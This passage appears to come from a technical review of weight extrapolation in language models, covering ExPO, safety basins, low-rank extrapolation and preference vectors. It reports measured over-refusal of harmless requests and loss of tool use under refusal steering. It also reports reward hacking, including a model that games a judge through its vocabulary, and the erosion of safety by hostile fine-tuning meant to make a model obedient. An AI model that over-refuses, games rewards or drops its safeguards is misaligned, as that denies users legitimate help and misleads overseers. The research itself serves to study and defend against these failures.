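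The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered, and a better aligned checkpoint did not guarantee a better direction for extrapolation. Training with AdaGrad barely improved the model, which scored 3.42, but extrapolation to λ = 16 raised the score to 6.25, the highest in the comparison. RMSprop trained a better model, which scored 4.88, but extrapolation raised its score only to 5.08.

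### Pairs that fail

ExPO usually failed when Zheng and colleagues used a pretrained model as θ0 and an SFT model as θ1. Preference scores did not improve, and some models collapsed, failing to end their answers or putting formatting symbols in the wrong places. ExPO assumes that Δθ is small, but the change from a pretrained model to an SFT model is not, and SFT also teaches the model new things, such as conversation format. Gemma-3-12B, whose Δθ also started from the pretrained model, got worse on most tests past λ = 1.

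Storm-7B is a more worrying case because it looks suitable for extrapolation. It had gone through three rounds of DPO, and extrapolating by as little as α = 0.1 made it collapse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the reward model used in its training. If so, training had already moved the weights as far in that direction as they could go without the model collapsing, and the premise that training stopped short was false.

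The next premise is that θ1 was trained starting from θ0. When the two models came from different base models, the extrapolated model collapsed. The difference between their weights comes mostly from mismatched units, and none of it comes from training one model into the other. The two small networks described earlier have the same two units in opposite orders, and both output x. On the line through them, the network at λ = 1.5 outputs 4x.

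Pairs of models that had been through separate alignment training didn't gain either. Suppose two models start from the same weights θ, and training changes one by A and the other by B. Extrapolating past the second gives

θ + (1 + α)B − αA

This amplifies B but also subtracts part of A. If A also improved the model, subtracting it undoes some of that improvement. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes such a case in traffic simulation, with one model tuned for realistic driving scenarios and another for dangerous ones. Preference scores fell sharply when the mixing weight between the two models went outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding multiples of the learned preference vectors was much more stable.

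Extrapolation between separate runs can still work if the runs differ in only one way. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained copies of one SFT model to write programs. The lenient run rewarded programs that passed small tests, and the strict run also required them to pass large ones, on which slow programs run out of time. On the line through the two models' weights, with the lenient model at 0 and the strict one at 1, the share of hard problems solved barely changed from −0.5 to 1.5. Past the strict model, programs exceeded their time and memory limits even less often, but more of them gave wrong answers. Further out, models increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing, and the share of problems solved dropped. The stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 32 billion.

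The formula may explain why this pair did better. Any large part that A and B share is multiplied by (1 + α) − α, which is 1, so it stays at its trained size and only the differences between A and B grow. Here the shared part would include most of what both models had learned about programming.

### Whether preference gains are safety gains

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure how much a judge likes a model's answers to mostly ordinary requests, not whether the model refuses harmful ones. A model could therefore gain ten points in win rate while becoming either more or less willing to help with a crime. Zheng and colleagues warn that a more useful model is also more useful to people with malicious aims, and say that models need additional safety training before deployment.

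In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied ExPO's formula to a model trained specifically for safety. They first taught Llama-3-8B to give harmless answers through SFT on 2,000 examples, then trained it on 2,000 pairs of harmful and harmless answers, using LoRA. At λ = 1.9, the model refused nearly all harmful requests. Its results on four shortened benchmarks of knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

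This is the most direct evidence that going past the aligned checkpoint can strengthen refusal, but it is weak evidence about side effects. In benchmarks of this kind, the model chooses between given options, so the results can miss over-refusal and a decline in writing quality. The training was also light, with few examples and a very low learning rate, so Δθ was probably small and left plenty of room to extrapolate past λ = 1.

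Perin and colleagues found much less room to extrapolate. They compared low-rank extrapolation with ordinary extrapolation of the whole Δθ on a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The attack success rate was already zero at λ = 1, so refusals could not improve. Helpfulness fell from 2.08 out of 5 at λ = 1 to 1.60 at λ = 2 and 1.53 at λ = 2.25. They describe the model as broken at λ = 2.25, where its replies to harmful requests included strings of unrelated sentences.

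That model breaks ExPO's premises in two ways. Its DPO training started from the pretrained model, and it used ten times Zephyr's learning rate for about three times as many steps. Extrapolation also made its answers shorter, and at λ = 2 some of its refusals were just the word "No". Zephyr's training data favoured longer answers, and extrapolation made its answers longer still, but training that rewards harmlessness can apparently teach a model to say as little as possible.

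Ordinary extrapolation also did not reliably protect the model against later tampering. After a small hostile fine-tuning run starting from λ = 1, the average attack success rate was 84%. Starting from λ = 1.5 reduced this to 51%, but starting from 1.75 or 2 left it at about 85%. Each figure averages only three runs, and results varied a lot between runs in some settings, so the dip at 1.5 may not be real.

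A single λ scales helpfulness and harmlessness together. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give each its own scale factor in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. Starting from one SFT checkpoint, they use DPO to train a helpful model, a harmless model, and a reversed version of each on the same data with the labels swapped. They subtract each reversed model's weights from its counterpart's to get a helpfulness vector and a harmlessness vector, then add both, scaled, to the SFT model. If swapping the labels moves the weights about equally far in the opposite direction, each vector is about twice as long as an ordinary Δθ, so a scale factor of 1 corresponds to roughly λ = 2.

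With both factors at 1, GPT-4o rated the resulting Llama-3.1-8B model 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness. Safe-RLHF, a reinforcement learning method that trains for both at once, scored 5.94 and 8.44. A version of DPO that puts safety first scored 5.60 and 6.53. On each of three base models, Liang and colleagues' method ranked first of five for helpfulness and second or third for harmlessness. Changing the factors shifted both ratings smoothly. An ordinary Δθ doesn't let users choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the training data have already fixed it.

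## How far the weights can move before safety or coherence fails

The best extrapolation setting can be very close to one where scores drop steeply, as the partly trained Zephyr models showed. Whether a step causes this drop depends on its direction as well as its length. Safety and coherence can also fail separately. Some altered models answer harmful requests fluently, while others still refuse them after losing the ability to do simple arithmetic.

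### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far the weights of open chat models can move in a random direction before the models stop refusing harmful requests. They drew a random number from a normal distribution for every weight, rescaled the numbers in each layer to have the same norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as that layer's weights, and added α times the result to the model's weights. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its norm, which makes models of different sizes comparable.

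Peng and colleagues moved each model's weights in small steps from the aligned checkpoint (α = 0) out to α = ±0.5. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and plotted the attack success rate (ASR) against α. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, the ASR stayed near its original value over a range around α = 0, then jumped almost vertically. They call the flat region a safety basin. Llama-2-13B-chat had a wider basin than Llama-2-7B-chat.

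The scorer searched for refusal phrases, so it counted nonsense as a successful attack. Along one random direction from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model at α = −0.25 solved an arithmetic problem correctly and also complied with a request for a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused the tutorial but responded that the arithmetic problem left out information. At 0.5 on either side, it produced only fragments. Perplexity stayed low until about 0.4. In at least some directions, then, the model becomes unsafe at the edge of the basin while it is still coherent, but the outermost part of the plot shows a model that no longer writes coherent text. Scoring with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, gave a similar basin.

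To reduce the plot to one number, Peng and colleagues propose the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR) for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where ASR is below 100

The VISAGE score is an average over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3 in one comparison and 77.4 in another. Read literally, the definition leaves out every point with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100, so the score measures how deep a safety basin is and largely ignores its width. Width is more useful for judging how far the weights can move. Suppose one model has an ASR of 0 up to α = 0.2 on both sides and 100 beyond, while another keeps an ASR of 0 up to α = 0.4. Both models score 100, even though the second basin is twice as wide. Averaging over all points from α = −0.5 to 0.5 would give 40 and 80.

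Peng and colleagues argue that a model's VISAGE score predicts how well its safety survives fine-tuning. After training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama, which had the higher VISAGE score, was slightly safer in both cases, but two models that differ by only a few points are a very weak test of the claim.

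The basin also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Without its default prompt, an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from a VISAGE score of 74.1 to 20.8. Small weight changes sometimes increased resistance to jailbreaks. Four of six published jailbreak prompts worked on the original Llama-2-7B-chat, but they were much less effective on some copies with slightly altered weights. Attackers had tuned those prompts against particular models, so a small random change to the weights was enough to make them work less well. An extrapolated model could therefore look more robust than it is if the test reuses jailbreaks written for the model at λ = 1.

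### Why direction matters more than distance

Testing random directions reveals very little about the line through θ0 and θ1. In n dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights, so a random step moves a model along Δθ by only about a hundred-thousandth of the step's length. A model could have a very large basin in random directions and still fail just past λ = 1.

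Peng and colleagues also tested the line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B-chat. With the chat model's prompt format, safety hardly changed near λ = 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, Gemma-3-12B's hate speech score fell by 28 points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, so we can't assume that safety is stable near the aligned checkpoint.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of direction at the same distance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. In random directions, every ability had a basin. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, while the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge.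 Basins were hard to see in a Qwen model with half a billion weights and became clearer as models grew.

Peng and colleagues had concluded that only safety has basins, because Llama-2's scores on three multiple-choice subjects changed gradually and sometimes peaked away from α = 0. The two results may differ because of how the answers were scored. Chen and colleagues found sharp edges when they marked a model's written answers right or wrong, but smooth curves when they measured the probability the model assigned to answers. A model's tendency to refuse may likewise weaken steadily across the basin and affect the ASR only when answering becomes more likely than refusing. Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold doesn't fully explain basins, because answers inside the basin often changed in wording and structure but stayed correct.

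They then searched for the worst direction by training the weight change to do as much damage as possible at a fixed length. Along it, all abilities collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Fine-tuning directions fell between this extreme and the random ones. The line from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version looked like a random direction, with a wide basin. The line towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, had a narrower basin. Along the line towards a model fine-tuned briefly on harmful answers, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

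Statistical tests on random directions cannot rule out directions that break safety. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues show with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave safety intact at a certain distance. But alignment and fine-tuning don't move the weights in random directions, and a few bad directions among billions are enough to make safety fail.

They also prove a limit on the damage that any change can do, whatever its direction. It applies to a model with fresh random noise in its weights. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of s in every weight and the noisy model's expected score is p on a scale from 0 to 1. After a change of length d, the expected score is at least

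Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, they use s = 0.003 and p = 0.9. A change of length 0.003 then leaves a score of at least 0.61, and the guarantee reaches 0.5 at a length of 0.0038.

These distances are tiny. Noise of 0.003 in each of seven billion weights has a total length of about 250, so the model tolerates a random change roughly 65,000 times as long as the one at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. Even reinforcement learning, which moved the weights far less than DPO or SFT in Cai and colleagues' comparison, produced an average change of 0.01. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as loose, but it is useful in practice because it suggests that wider basins should help. They tested this by pretraining a small GPT-2 model with noise in its weights throughout. It withstood more random noise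 and lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning.

### Low-rank extrapolation

Perin and colleagues designed low-rank extrapolation (LoX) around the idea that later fine-tuning weakens the strongest components of the alignment update.

The evidence comes from four versions of Llama-2-7B, aligned with DPO on between 22,500 and 65,600 preference pairs and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers measured what share of the total weight change lay in the ten strongest output directions of the alignment update. In the version with the least alignment data, this share fell from 0.43 to 0.17 during fine-tuning, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 53%. In the version with the most alignment data, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 and the attack success rate rose only to 15%.

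However, the share can fall even if fine-tuning leaves the safety component alone. Suppose the share is 0.4, and fine-tuning adds a change as long as the alignment update, at right angles to it and entirely outside the ten directions. The total change becomes √2 times as long, so the share drops to 0.28 even though the part inside the ten directions is unchanged. The measurements therefore show that fine-tuning dilutes the strongest components, but not that it reverses them.

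LoX makes up for the expected dilution in advance by enlarging the k strongest components of each matrix's update. Written with the strengths σ and the directions u and v of the singular value decomposition, the new matrix is

W = W0 + ΔW + α(σ1u1v1ᵀ + … + σkukvkᵀ)

This requires no training, only the two checkpoints and a choice of k and α.

Perin and colleagues set k to the effective rank, which they define as the smallest k at which adding only the first k components to the starting checkpoint brings the ASR within one percentage point of the aligned model's. It was 6 for the Llama-2-7B model with 65,600 preference pairs, though it could be 5, because they tried only 4, 6 and 8. It was 3 for another Llama-2 model with less alignment data and for two Mistral models. A few components out of thousands per matrix are evidently enough to make these models refuse. But the test doesn't measure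 helpfulness, so a model that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also pass.

### Safety after later fine-tuning

The main experiment fine-tuned the Llama-2 model with and without LoX, at k = 6 and α = 1.25. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain general instructions with any safety-related examples removed. Two are hostile. One has 100 harmful examples, and the other has ten examples that teach the model to regard itself as absolutely obedient. Perin and colleagues also tested SafeInst, a defence that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table gives the ASR afterwards:

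| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Obedience examples | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX lowered the ASR in every case and had little effect on later usefulness. GSM8K accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, while helpfulness after training on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX (2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.07). SafeInst did better than LoX on Alpaca, Dolly and the obedience examples, and equally well on GSM8K. But SafeInst works only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to include the safety examples, whereas LoX changes the model before anyone else receives it.

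More intensive fine-tuning weakened the protection. In longer runs on Dolly, the attack success rate was 60% for the most helpful model without LoX and 33% for the most helpful model with it. In the most aggressive runs on GSM8K, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it.

The results were also less consistent for other aligned models:

| Model | Preference pairs | α | GSM8K | Alpaca | Obedience examples |
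|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 1.25 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69.3% → 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 1.25 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48.3% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 0.5 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 36.6% → 3.3% |

For the Llama-2 model with less alignment data, LoX made the obedience attack more successful. For both Mistral models, it barely helped against fine-tuning on Alpaca, the kind of data an ordinary developer might use. The Mistral model with more alignment data wrote nonsense at larger values of α, so Perin and colleagues had to reduce α to 0.5. The other Mistral model had the same effective rank but tolerated an α of 1.25, so effective rank does not predict the α at which a model will break.

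The obedience figures need particular caution because each is an average of only three runs, and results varied widely between runs. The main Llama-2 model had ASRs of 12%, 38% and 77% with LoX, and one of the Mistral models had 68%, 0% and 42% without LoX.

Some results vary less between runs and are harder to dismiss. At α = 0.5, the main Llama-2 model had an average ASR of 97.6% after the obedience attack, with all three runs at 97% or 98%, compared with an average of 84.3% without LoX. The average was still 93.6% at α = 0.75 and fell below 50% only from α = 1. A small step in the "safe" direction left the model more vulnerable to this attack than no step. The effective rank was not the best choice of k here either, since using 100 components at α = 1 gave an average of 7.3%.

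### From a narrow valley to flatter ground

Perin and colleagues explain the benefit of LoX with a map of the ASR around the aligned model. One axis is the direction in which LoX moves the weights, and the other is the average direction of later fine-tuning, made perpendicular to the first. The aligned model sits in a narrow valley of low ASR, and fine-tuning moves it out. LoX moves the model to a broad, flat region where the ASR is equally low and fine-tuning of the same size no longer takes it outside the region.

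The valley can be narrow even though the basins are wide in random directions. Perin and colleagues mapped distances only up to about 10 along the LoX direction, because models further out were broken, while Qwen2.5-7B withstood random changes with a length of about 250. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it illustrates how much more effect a step can have when its direction comes from training.

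The maps cover only Alpaca and GSM8K, and the fine-tuned models don't lie on them, so Perin and colleagues plot the nearest point on the map to each model. The obedience results also don't fit the simplest version of the explanation, in which LoX steadily moves the model away from an edge. In that case α = 0.5 should have helped a little, but it made matters worse. The ground between the valley and the flat area may be uneven in directions that the maps leave out.

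### Why the whole difference breaks sooner

Extrapolating the whole weight difference broke the output at a smaller α than extrapolating only its strongest components. In the main Llama-2 model, Perin and colleagues judged the output broken at α = 1.25 for the whole difference and at α = 1.5 for the first six components. The largest usable values were 1 and 1.25, which are one step apart in the search.

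Their explanation is that the weaker components contain mostly noise. Every training example leaves traces in the weights, and many of these traces are unrelated to safety. At λ = 1 the model has adapted to them. Scaling up the whole difference enlarges them in every layer, while LoX leaves them at their trained size.

A simpler explanation is that extrapolating the whole difference takes a longer step. In the average matrix, the ten strongest output directions contained 0.39 of the update's length, so the first six can contain no more than that. At α = 1.25, LoX therefore adds at most about half the length of Δθ, whereas extrapolating the whole difference adds 1.25 times its length. Matching LoX's step length with the whole difference requires an α of about 0.5, and at that setting the average ASR after the obedience attack was 51%, not far from the 42.3% with LoX.

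The helpfulness scores also give no sign that the weaker components cause most of the damage. Before any later fine-tuning, LoX lowered helpfulness by 0.29 points out of 5 with a step at most half the length of Δθ, while extrapolating by the whole of Δθ (α = 1) lowered it by 0.48. LoX therefore lowered helpfulness more for the length of its step. Enlarging the strongest component also seemed to do harm of its own in Ye and colleagues' experiments. LoX may have an advantage mainly because it takes a short step along the components that affect refusals most. Comparing the two methods at equal step lengths, and measuring coherence as well as ASR, would show whether this is the reason.

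Replies broke down gradually as the weights moved further. At their largest usable settings, both methods produced curt refusals of harmful requests, such as "No such thing" from the LoX model. At the next setting up, many replies were ungrammatical or unrelated to the request.

### Over-refusal grows with strength

A model can become useless without losing its grammar if it refuses too many harmless requests. The clearest measurements of this come from adding a refusal direction to a model's activations. Joad and colleagues tried this at several strengths in Gemma-2-9B, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests chosen so that the original model refused half of each. Averaging their results over the 11 refusal directions gives:

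| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 94% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 55% |
| 60 | 99% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% |

The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is widest at strength 10, at about 71 points, and has almost closed by strength 100. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 blocked another 2% of harmful requests and another 32% of harmless ones. Harmful requests are presumably closer to the model's refusal threshold to begin with, so a low strength is enough to make it refuse most of them, while a higher strength makes it refuse most harmless requests too.

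The fall in over-refusal between strengths 0 and 10 is suspicious, since adding a refusal direction shouldn't make a model answer more requests. The harmless requests in the "refused" half were chosen because the model had refused them once, and some were probably borderline cases that it would answer after any small change. The rise in over-refusal from strength 10 onwards is more reliable.

In the middle of the range, at strength 60, the direction for requests with missing information led the model to refuse 47% of harmless requests, while the directions for hate speech and crime each led it to refuse 100%. By strength 100, this difference had mostly disappeared.

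Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked at models that can act through software tools, for example by opening a patient's record or placing a trade. Fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe. In ordinary tool-use conditions, the five models made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that they had refused as plain chat. Gupta and colleagues then added a refusal direction at increasing strengths. The table compares each unsteered model with the same model at the highest strength they tried before at least a quarter of its outputs became degenerate, meaning repetitive or not recognisable as language:

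| Model | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on harmless requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% | 0% → 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% | 3% → 8% |
| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% | 3% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% | 22% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% | 3% → 41% |

No strength removed nearly all unsafe calls without a large loss of legitimate tool use or coherence. Refusal rates alone don't capture much of this loss. Mistral refused only 8% of harmless requests in words, but it had almost stopped using its tools. Smaller steps sometimes did little damage. At a lower strength, Mistral's unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% with no loss of legitimate tool use.

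Steering also did more to stop the models from acting than to make their actions safe. Before steering, 88% of Qwen's calls on harmful requests were unsafe. At the strength in the table, Qwen made fewer calls, but 76% of them were still unsafe. At the next strength up, 51% of Qwen's outputs were degenerate, and the other models ranged from 36% to 100%.

### What carries over to the weights

These strength curves come from changing activations, so the strengths can't be converted into values of λ. A weight change doesn't push every request equally, so over-refusal may start much later along the line, or the model may break down first.

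The order of events probably does carry over. Refusals of harmful requests reach their ceiling first, and after that the ASR doesn't show how fast over-refusal is rising. The tool results are also a reason to count completed tasks as well as refusals on harmless requests at each λ.

The nearest equivalent in the weights is the harmlessness vector of Liang and colleagues. They found that training on the original labels and training on the swapped ones moved the weights in only partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity between −0.47 and −0.68 for harmlessness (−1 would mean exact opposites). If the two changes are equally long, adding the full vector moves the model about 1.5 to 1.7 times as far along the ordinary harmlessness difference as training did, and also some distance perpendicular to it. A scale factor of 1 is therefore closer to λ = 1.5 or 1.7 than to the 2 that exact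 opposites would give.

This larger step, using the full vectors rather than only the ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness differences, raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score on a preference model's scale from 1.27 to 3.25. Its helpfulness score also rose, from 1.45 to 2.00, and two other models improved on both measures. When Liang and colleagues searched over scale factors, scores rose smoothly to a peak near 1. The peak suggests that going further would have made the models worse, though the smooth curve is more reassuring than the sudden drops in some other experiments.

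At a scale factor of 1, the Llama-3.1-8B model refused 10% of harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA, a measure of over-refusal, compared with 21% for Safe-RLHF and about 7% for the version of DPO that puts safety first. Without the same test at other scale factors, we can't tell whether refusals of harmless questions rise as steeply when the weights are moved as they do when the activations are.

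How the vectors were made had a much larger effect. Liang and colleagues built a second set with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward model's score. At the same scale factor, Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the model refused 70% of the harmless questions. The smaller Llama model refused 71% and Mistral-7B refused 83%, compared with 16% and 26%, respectively, with the DPO vectors.

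The PPO vectors were also hard to reproduce. Across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the harmlessness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.999 for DPO. The weight changes of the harmless models alone were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.90. Subtracting the reversed model probably cancels much of what PPO does in every run, so more of what remains is specific to each run. Most of these models still refused harmless questions, so the over-refusal seems to have come from the reward more than from any one direction in the weights.

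## How extrapolation amplifies flaws in the reward

The PPO models probably refused so many harmless questions because their reward favoured refusal too strongly. Every reward only approximates what developers want, and training moves the weights towards whatever increases it. Suppose the people who compare answers usually pick the more accurate one but also tend to prefer confident wording. Each update then makes the model slightly more accurate and slightly more confident. Δθ is the sum of these updates and doesn't separate the two changes, so scaling it amplifies both, as happened with answer length under ExPO.

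Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. A hack too slight to notice at λ = 1 may be obvious at λ = 3.

### Measured reward and true quality

An invented example shows how reward and quality can come apart along the line. Suppose that

measured reward = 3λ − 0.25λ²

true quality = 3λ − λ²

| λ | Measured reward | True quality |
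|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | −18 |

Quality peaks at λ = 1.5 and falls back to its value at the aligned checkpoint by λ = 2, so overshoot begins there. At λ = 3 the model is no better than it was before alignment training, but measured reward keeps rising until λ = 6.

The reward and quality curves have the same slope at λ = 0, so reward tracks quality closely at first. The gap between them is 0.75λ², which quadruples each time λ doubles. Someone who checked only the models between the checkpoints would see reward and quality rise together throughout that range.

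Choosing λ by measured reward therefore works only if the search stops early. A search with an upper limit of 1.5 picks 1.5, which happens to be the best value, but a search with a limit of 3 picks 3 and loses everything that training gained. ExPO's search on released models stopped at λ = 1.5, and nobody could have told from the reward model's scores alone whether a larger λ would help.

### Overoptimisation during training

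The same pattern occurs in ordinary training, where researchers call it overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that as training optimises harder against a reward model, the reward keeps rising, while an independent measure of quality first improves and then declines.

Later work found that the curve can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's answers by their scores. Depending on the conditions, answer quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An imperfect reward doesn't always cause a decline. For example, a reward model that rates every answer 2 points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-rated one does no harm.

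Quality can also stay the same while the score rises. In a case from Wahi's earlier work, a judge model accepted 23.1% of another model's explanations before an edit to that model's prompt, and 80.0% after it. The edit had made the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at its task of identifying defects.

Wahi argues that the distance a model moves from its starting point doesn't by itself determine how much it hacks the reward. A model can move far in a direction where the reward stays accurate, or move only slightly and reach a nearby exploit. For the same reason, no value of λ is a safe limit for every Δθ.

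### A fixed line and an optimiser that keeps searching

Extrapolation differs from further training because it adjusts only one number, λ. Suppose a reward favours both long answers and flattery, and training up to λ = 1 has added 100 words to the average answer but hasn't yet produced any flattery. If behaviour stays proportional to λ, the average answer at λ = 3 will be 300 words longer than at λ = 0 and still contain no flattery.

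If training ran three times as long, the optimiser would update on the reward for every new batch of answers. Answers might stop growing at 150 extra words if longer ones no longer scored higher, and the model might learn to flatter. Further training can thus find exploits that extrapolation misses. Extrapolation, however, can push an exploit past the point where it increases even the flawed reward, which happens beyond λ = 6 in the example with two curves.

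Trying several values of λ and keeping the one with the highest reward brings back a little of the search against the reward. Wahi distinguishes between selecting from a fixed set of candidates, as here, and repeatedly revising against the same scorer, where each exploit can build on the last. With five values of λ, the reward's mistakes can affect which model is chosen only if they differ between the five models.

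Neither process rules out new kinds of failure. The ExPO models that collapsed put formatting symbols in the wrong places, which no reward had reinforced. The weights had moved too far for the network to work properly.

### A reward hack in programming

The *Correctness vs Efficiency* study from Meta tests extrapolation on a flaw that the researchers deliberately built into the reward. (Its lead author is a different Zheng from the one who led the work on ExPO.) In competitive programming, a program must produce the right answer within time and memory limits. Small inputs rarely expose a slow method. Comparing every item in a list with every other takes about 10,000 steps for 100 items but about a trillion for a million.

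Zheng and colleagues defined six increasingly strict rewards for writing programs. Five of them give credit if a program passes every test with an input below a certain length, with cutoffs ranging from 100 characters to a million. The strictest requires the program to pass every test. They trained a separate copy of the same SFT model on each reward, without a KL penalty. They did this for a 32-billion-parameter model in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working in a terminal with file access. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only in the first setting.

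They then ran every model's programs on the full set of tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The table gives the results for the larger model's reasoning runs on the hard problems, averaged over three runs per reward:

| Training reward | Over the time or memory limit | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs below 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

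The stricter reward halved the failures it targeted, but solve rates on the full benchmark were nearly the same under the two rewards, at 61.7% and 61.6%. On problems near the limit of its ability, a model often gets a fast algorithm wrong or runs out of time with a simple one.

A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so the slow programs can't all be assumed correct. When Zheng and colleagues allowed 100 times as long, only 16% to 40% of these programs passed every test, depending on the setting and reward. Many still timed out, and for those the researchers relied mainly on another language model's assessment of the code. They eventually reclassified 5% to 32% of the "too slow" programs as wrong. The trade-off between slow and wrong programs remained after this correction.

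### Extrapolating past the stricter reward

Zheng and colleagues' α works like λ on the line between a lenient and a strict model, where 0 is the lenient model and 1 is the strict one. Interpolated weights between the two reproduced the trade-off that otherwise took six training runs to map.

Wrong programs continued to replace slow ones past the strict model, and the reverse happened past the lenient model. This pattern was clearest in the terminal setting. The solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5 and fell at the extremes, mostly because models ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer. In the 7-billion-weight model, such format errors dominated below α = −1.

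Although the solve rate is flat, different models along the line solve different problems. With ten attempts per problem, every model solved 24.4% of the hard problems, no model solved 28.5%, and only some solved the remaining 47.2%. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems, a pool of models between the two trained ones solved 79, and adding extrapolated models brought the total to 88. Some of that gain comes from making more attempts. With 250 attempts in total for each, the best pool of five models beat the best single model by 3.3%, and the researchers had chosen that pool using the same problems.

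On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the extrapolated model at α = 2 solved, Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation also made the programs faster. The extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. When the strict model's program took over a second, the extrapolated model's was faster 71% of the time, and the average speedup was 1.30-fold. A judge model attributed about half of the clear improvements to better algorithms or data structures, and a third to faster input and output or similar savings. The comparison leaves out every problem that the extrapolated model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model is more useful overall.

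### The choice of checkpoints

Extrapolation suppressed the hack here but made it worse in the example with two curves, because the two cases use different pairs of checkpoints to define the line. Suppose training with the lenient reward adds 10 units of programming skill and 6 units of a preference for slow shortcuts, while training with the strict reward adds 10 and 2. Extrapolating from the SFT model through the lenient one with λ = 1.5 gives 15 units of skill and 9 of the shortcut preference. Extrapolating from the lenient model through the strict one with the same λ leaves skill at 10 and reduces the shortcut preference to 0.

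The second line also amplifies whatever else the strict reward changed. If the strict reward raised the tendency to attempt overambitious algorithms from 1 unit to 3, then λ = 1.5 raises it to 4. That matches the extra wrong answers in the real experiment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a direction built from two rewards may affect more than one behaviour.

The method therefore needs a second reward that closes the loophole and changes as little else as possible. For programs, a developer can add larger tests. Writing a stricter version of a reward model is much harder when nobody has identified its mistakes, so this remedy suits known flaws better than hidden ones.

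Extrapolation helped less with a different pair of models. Zheng and colleagues trained one model to succeed on its first attempt and another to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolating between the two models gave a smooth trade-off between these aims, but extrapolation added only modest gains.

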